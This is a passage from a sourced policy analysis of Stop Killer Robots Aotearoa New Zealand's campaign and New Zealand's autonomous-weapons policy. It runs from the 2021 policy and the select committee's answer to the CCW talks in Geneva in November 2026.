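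But the campaign had kept the subject in front of ministers for years, and its people supplied much of the expertise Twyford drew on. Mary Wareham's organisation spoke at his August dialogue, and Hughes belonged to the government's disarmament advisory committee. According to The Conversation, the international campaign was counting Twyford's commitment among its "key actions and achievements" in August, three months before there was a policy. That was premature, but it suggests that the two sides were working closely. Most likely, the campaign made a policy easier to write and Twyford decided to write one. It is impossible to know how long New Zealand would have waited without the campaign.

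### Three objections

The campaign welcomed the policy as "a good basis to move forward" and then named three weaknesses.

The campaign's main objection was that the ministers had proposed to ban only weapons that were unpredictable or uncontrollable, not those that target people. A sensor-guided gun that reliably fired at every person who entered a marked zone would be predictable, and a commander could switch it off, but a machine would still be selecting and killing people. The campaign wanted a separate ban on all systems that target people, however reliable. It also wanted a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and specific duties to maintain that control over weapons that remained legal. The government's policy came close to including those specific duties.

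The government had some room to reply, because its test refers to ethical as well as legal requirements. A future minister could argue that no weapon aimed at people by software would ever meet those requirements, and Twyford's own words about machines taking human lives would support that argument. But the minute does not draw that conclusion, and the ministers preferred "appropriately nuanced" rules for different degrees of autonomy. A ban based on the target would conflict with that approach, because it would cover even a fairly simple system designed to attack people. The Ipsos poll suggests that the campaign was closer to public feeling on this. Among those who opposed the weapons, 66 percent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42 percent worried about technical failures. Making the weapons more predictable would help with the failures but do little to address the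 moral objection.

The second objection was the lack of a national law. The campaign argued that a treaty would take years even after negotiations began, and that New Zealand could legislate in the meantime without other countries' agreement. Human Rights Watch added that a domestic ban would strengthen the emerging international norm and deserved support from all parties. The Canterbury scholars thought a bill would test the government's sincerity and might "expose a lack of serious commitment to principle".

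Every commitment in the policy is about diplomacy, and Twyford's announcement did not mention domestic legislation. His remark at Otago that his role was purely international may help to explain the omission, although he was talking about the armed forces in general, not the petition. It would also be hard to draft a ban that stopped work on weapons and left ordinary robotics alone without first taking stock of what it would cover. The scholars had called for a stocktake of the relevant research in New Zealand's universities and companies, and of the weapons its partners were likely to deploy. The difficulty of drafting a ban is a good reason to do that stocktake first, but a weaker reason to leave a law out of the policy altogether.

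The campaign's third objection was to the interim steps, such as guidelines and declarations, which it feared "aggressive states" would encourage in order to delay anything binding. The ministers had partly anticipated this, writing that such steps would be "without prejudice" to later binding measures. MFAT still describes voluntary initiatives as interim measures on the way to binding rules. That wording protects New Zealand's own position, but it cannot stop another government from signing a declaration and then treating the matter as settled. However, a single opponent could block a treaty in the CCW indefinitely, so refusing all interim steps might leave states with no new rules.

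The campaign hoped the government would deal with these points as it developed the policy. In 2022 MFAT set up a working group for that purpose. MFAT said officials from the ministry, the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Force and the police would meet eight outside experts online for four one-day sessions a year, initially for twelve months. The ministry chose the experts from volunteers. The eight included Marnie Lloydd, a speaker at Peace Movement Aotearoa's 2015 forum, but not Hughes or Wareham. MFAT now lists the group's meetings as paused.

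### The select committee's answer

The petition moved slowly through Parliament. According to the campaign, it first went to a committee that did not generally work on humanitarian disarmament. This was probably the Petitions Committee, which takes petitions on any subject. The Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee, which had heard Wareham's case for a treaty in 2019, did not receive the petition until June 2022. Christian World Service wrote in October 2021 that the petition was already before the foreign affairs committee, but the campaign, as the petitioner, was better placed to know.

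The campaign had given its oral evidence on 7 April, two months before the transfer, so the report was written by a different committee from the one that had heard the campaigners. The campaign complained that this committee "chose not to be briefed" on what had happened since. Charity Data's *Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade*, a list of the committee's reports, includes one on a disarmament briefing, dated 30 September 2022, so the committee was not neglecting disarmament in general. The report on Hughes's petition followed on 31 October, and the campaign says it came out in November.

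According to the campaign, all the submissions in support of the petition stressed the urgent need for action within New Zealand. They came from the appointed members of the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, from AI researchers in an open letter, from young people in the Youth Call for Action, and from eight NGOs and individuals. Some of these supporters were close to the campaign. Hughes sat on the advisory committee, yDISARM had issued the Youth Call, and Christian World Service, a coalition member, also made a submission. The advisory committee's support still mattered because people appointed to advise the government on disarmament wanted more than it had offered.

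The committee did not fully support the request for domestic action, but it said that national legislation and guidelines should accompany the international work. The campaign treated this as a disappointment, though the committee had gone further than ministers had a year earlier by accepting that New Zealand should legislate at some stage. The remaining dispute was about timing. A law that accompanies international work can wait for that work to advance, but by December 2022 the campaign thought the CCW talks were "clearly going nowhere" and concluded that New Zealand should legislate first.

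The campaign made its other complaints in a release on 23 December. It accused the committee of a "disappointing lack of understanding" and said that one passage apparently confused autonomous search-and-rescue systems with autonomous weapons. If so, that was a serious mistake, because the case for a law depends on being able to tell the two apart. The campaign also criticised the committee for not addressing the flaws in the 2021 policy, especially the lack of a ban on weapons that target people. This complaint is less persuasive, because the campaign had written the petition almost a year before the policy existed, and neither of the petition's requests mentioned a separate ban on such weapons. The committee could have gone further, but it had not been asked to review the policy.

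In the same release, the campaign asked the government to add the missing requirements to its policy and to take a leading role in starting treaty negotiations as soon as possible. It said that more than 70 governments had called for binding new law and that states might need to negotiate it outside the CCW. On domestic action, the campaign used milder wording than in the petition, asking the government "to put some effort into really considering" how to keep New Zealand and New Zealanders out of the development and deployment of autonomous weapons.

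## The campaign since 2023 and its turn to military AI

The campaign had lost patience with the CCW by the end of 2022, and two months later it could point to states acting outside the convention. Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments on 23 and 24 February 2023, and 33 states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomy in weapons. Officials from the United States and 12 other countries also attended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*. The New Zealand campaign's response, published by Scoop on 27 February as *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, described the call as historic. The call was not binding, and the countries investing most in such weapons had not joined it. But nearly a whole region had asked for a treaty without needing the consent of Russia or the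 United States.

A week earlier, at a conference in The Hague, the United States had announced a different approach, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it take on no new legal obligations. The international Stop Killer Robots campaign ranked the declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN talks, in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023). The Netherlands promoted a similar statement and listed 57 countries as supporters. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* contrasted both texts with the Costa Rican call, because neither addressed the need for new law.

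The American declaration also covered military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. Campaigners who worked only on killer robots would have had little to say about those other uses.

### From killer robots to target lists

In April 2025 Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand told the UN that since 2023 their campaign had also covered military uses of AI, "as its perils became increasingly obvious". They did not say when in 2023 this began, but the February 2023 release was still about autonomous weapons. Their main example was Israel's conduct in Gaza over the previous eighteen months, which suggests that the change came late in 2023 or was gradual.

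According to the campaign, Israel used AI systems that suggested targets, which let it strike many targets with high explosives in a short time. The campaign said the result was "indiscriminate slaughter of civilians" and the systematic destruction of infrastructure that people need to survive. It cited no evidence of how much the software contributed to this and how much was due to commanders' decisions about what to bomb and how much civilian harm to accept.

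The case for wider rules does not depend on settling that question. A program that suggests targets but leaves a person to approve the strike is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it. But if the program produces targets faster than anyone can check them, the approval may be a formality. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report on a consultation held that year, records a similar worry from several governments, that human input is not enough if it has no real effect on how a system selects or attacks its targets.

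### What the campaign asked the UN for

The campaign responded to that consultation with a submission dated 25 May 2024, and reused much of the text in its submission of 11 April 2025 on military AI. Both submissions start with a call for a ban on autonomous systems designed or used to target people. Other autonomous systems could stay legal if operators kept meaningful human control over them. The campaign valued this control largely as a way to hold someone accountable.

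In 2013 the campaign wanted a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. The newer position is narrower in one respect, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles could be regulated instead of banned. The submissions still describe the campaign's aim as a treaty "to prohibit autonomy in weapon systems", older wording that no longer matches the detailed proposal.

Landmines provide the best precedent for a ban based on the target. Norwegian People's Aid and Mines Action Canada pointed out in the 2024 consultation that many states had banned antipersonnel mines while only regulating anti-vehicle mines. They also argued that a sensor cannot reliably tell when a soldier is surrendering, ill or wounded and so may no longer be attacked. The landmine precedent shows that governments can write a ban based on the target, but the main military powers might not accept one, since the United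 States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty.

In other respects the campaign now asks for much more than it did in 2013. It describes harmful uses of AI ranging from software that advises on targets, through algorithms that generate target lists, to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Its example of advisory software is Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used to mark people as suspected militants. The campaign wants a treaty to cover any system that automates significant decisions about generating targets, deploying forces or attacking.

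It is less clear how the treaty would treat a program that only writes target lists. The 2025 submission sets the ethical aim of protecting people from attack by "any system utilising digital code and/or sensors". Taken literally, that would rule out using most guided weapons against people, even if a person made every decision. The submission's part on the treaty's scope is more moderate, and would ban autonomous weapons that target people and impose duties on everything else. A list-writing program could fall under either the ban or the duties, and a government would need to know which before it could support the proposal.

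The campaign also wants the rules to apply to police, internal security, border control, prisons and places of detention. This follows from its moral objection to machines selecting people to attack, which applies at a border as much as on a battlefield. Such rules would be awkward to arrange under the CCW, which deals with armed conflict. In its submission to the 2024 consultation, the government said it was foreseeable that police in some countries would obtain autonomous weapons, and warned that authoritarian governments could use them against minorities (New Zealand, 2024). It did not propose that a treaty cover policing.

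The campaign's language became harsher between the two submissions. In 2024 it wrote that "many would argue" that states had already broken international law through their use of autonomy. A year later it stated this as fact and called the violations gross. It also alleged that the governments behind the UN resolution on military AI included states that had armed "Israel's genocidal attacks on Gaza" and states whose technology companies served Israel's military. It called "responsible" military AI "surely an oxymoron" and said that states developing their own AI targeting were promoting the idea to undermine a binding treaty.

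The international campaign, Stop Killer Robots, took part in the same 2025 consultation. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* described the campaign's goal as a treaty on autonomous weapons, and also supported "legal and other norms" to keep people in control of the use of force. The New Zealand campaign asked for one instrument covering both autonomous weapons and military AI. A combined instrument would leave fewer gaps, but its wider scope would also give reluctant governments more reasons to refuse it.

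### A new government keeps the policy

New Zealand changed government in November 2023, and Winston Peters returned as foreign minister. Peters had told the campaign in 2019 that existing law limited autonomous weapons, so the 2021 policy might have been at risk, but the new government reconfirmed it in January 2024. New Zealand had also co-sponsored the 2023 UN resolution that led to the 2024 consultation.

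RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024) quotes a briefing from that January in which officials told ministers that AI offered greater speed and accuracy, and that the country had to keep its access to technology needed for "interoperability with security partners". They said people would still have to oversee the systems to ensure that they complied with the laws of war and that someone was accountable for violations.

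In its submission that May, New Zealand kept to the 2021 approach of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It did not think a blanket ban "will be constructive or gain broad support at this time".

The campaign was no longer asking for a blanket ban either. Both it and New Zealand wanted a treaty that combined prohibitions with regulations and was not tied to particular technologies. Both also thought it was not enough for each country to review its own weapons. New Zealand pointed out that these reviews have no common standard and that governments don't have to share the results. The campaign wanted governments to be transparent about the reviews. They disagreed mainly about weapons that target people, which the campaign wanted to ban no matter how predictable they were.

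The government's legal analysis gives the campaign some support on that point. The submission described proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, as essentially a human decision that is difficult to turn into instructions for a machine. It also noted how quickly a combatant can drop out of the fighting and gain legal protection. Such changes matter most when the target is a person. The government still kept its general test of whether a weapon can meet legal and ethical requirements, rather than concluding that no autonomous weapon should target people.

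The New Zealand Defence Force's own use of AI, as RNZ described it in 2024, would hardly have conflicted with the ban the campaign sought. The force used AI to launch decoys automatically against torpedoes and missiles and to run simulations for research and training. The navy was also testing a drone called Blue Bottle. The campaign was more worried about what New Zealand's forces might use or support when working with allies.

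Policy work within New Zealand has slowed. The working group at MFAT is paused, so the government has lost one regular source of outside advice on these questions.

### Two readings of the American declaration

New Zealand endorsed the US-led Political Declaration in early 2024. The ministry presents this as an interim step towards binding rules, useful for sharing good practice and building norms. The campaign says New Zealand endorsed it "specifically to be compliant with US military doctrine".

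The campaign connected the endorsement to a wider change in defence policy. Citing the government's 2025 Defence Capability Plan, it quoted the aim of making New Zealand's forces a "combat capable force multiplier with enhanced lethality" and said this meant closer integration with the armed forces of Australia and the United States. A country with no military AI of its own could acquire it, or come to depend on it, through such integration.

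The January 2024 briefing partly supports this reading, because it shows that officials wanted New Zealand's technology to remain compatible with its partners'. But wanting compatible technology is a smaller commitment than deciding to follow American doctrine, and the campaign cited no document showing that following doctrine was the specific purpose. The ministry's explanation also fits the 2021 policy, which had already allowed for declarations as a step towards a treaty. Any government can call a voluntary commitment temporary, which weakens that explanation, but it is more convincing because New Zealand pressed for a treaty against American resistance in October 2026.

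### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Since 2024 a CCW expert group had been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, but it had not settled whether the agreement would be binding. By early September 2026, 76 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), and 130 had expressed general support for a binding instrument. The group's mandate was about to end, so CCW members had to decide what would follow at a review conference in November.

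New Zealand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations. They called for 25 days of talks in Geneva during 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's work (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal did not specify which weapons to prohibit, so New Zealand could support it without resolving its disagreement with the campaign about weapons that target people.

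Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the schedule allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Early in the conference, a clear majority of states backed Schialer's schedule, while about a dozen supported a one-year deadline like the one New Zealand's group had proposed.

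The conference, which ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November, adopted neither schedule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a series of concessions by supporters of a treaty on the final night. They first gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted an "instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding elements. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the work is to be finished by 2028 and that the instrument's legal force remains open.

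Løvold, who is openly sympathetic to a treaty, blamed both Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but said American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. The United States and the United Kingdom were still reluctant to commit to a binding protocol, so New Zealand had asked for a faster and firmer process than two of its closest security partners wanted. This is good evidence that endorsing the American declaration had not stopped New Zealand from pursuing a treaty, but it does not refute the campaign's separate claim that the country's forces are becoming more closely tied to American ones.

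One of the campaign's earlier warnings also proved correct at the conference. In its 2024 submission, the campaign had asked for negotiations in a forum "free from the threat of veto", but New Zealand's group proposed a protocol within the CCW, where Russia could block it. New Zealand has grounds for trying another route, since it told the UN in May 2024 that it saw value in a broader discussion in the General Assembly, where every country has a seat.

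### The campaign's present activity

Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of the international campaign, said after the conference that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. The national campaign and Peace Movement Aotearoa do not appear to have published their own response by early December 2026.

Their public work on the subject had already become less visible. None of the releases that Scoop lists under Peace Movement Aotearoa's name between February 2023 and March 2025 has killer robots in its title. The organisation published a disarmament guide for the 2023 election and criticised military spending. It also objected to New Zealand's part in RIMPAC, a large American-led naval exercise, and urged the government to act on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Israel. During those years it prepared both UN submissions, after discussing their content with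 member and supporting groups. The move to military AI brought the killer robots campaign closer to this other work, because both now concerned Gaza and New Zealand's military alliances.

Peace Movement Aotearoa was still active in 2026. In March it called New Zealand's stance on Iran shameful and criticised how the government applied international law to "its military friends and partners" (Asia Pacific Report, *New Zealand ‘shameful’ over Iran stance, says Peace Movement Aotearoa*, 2026).
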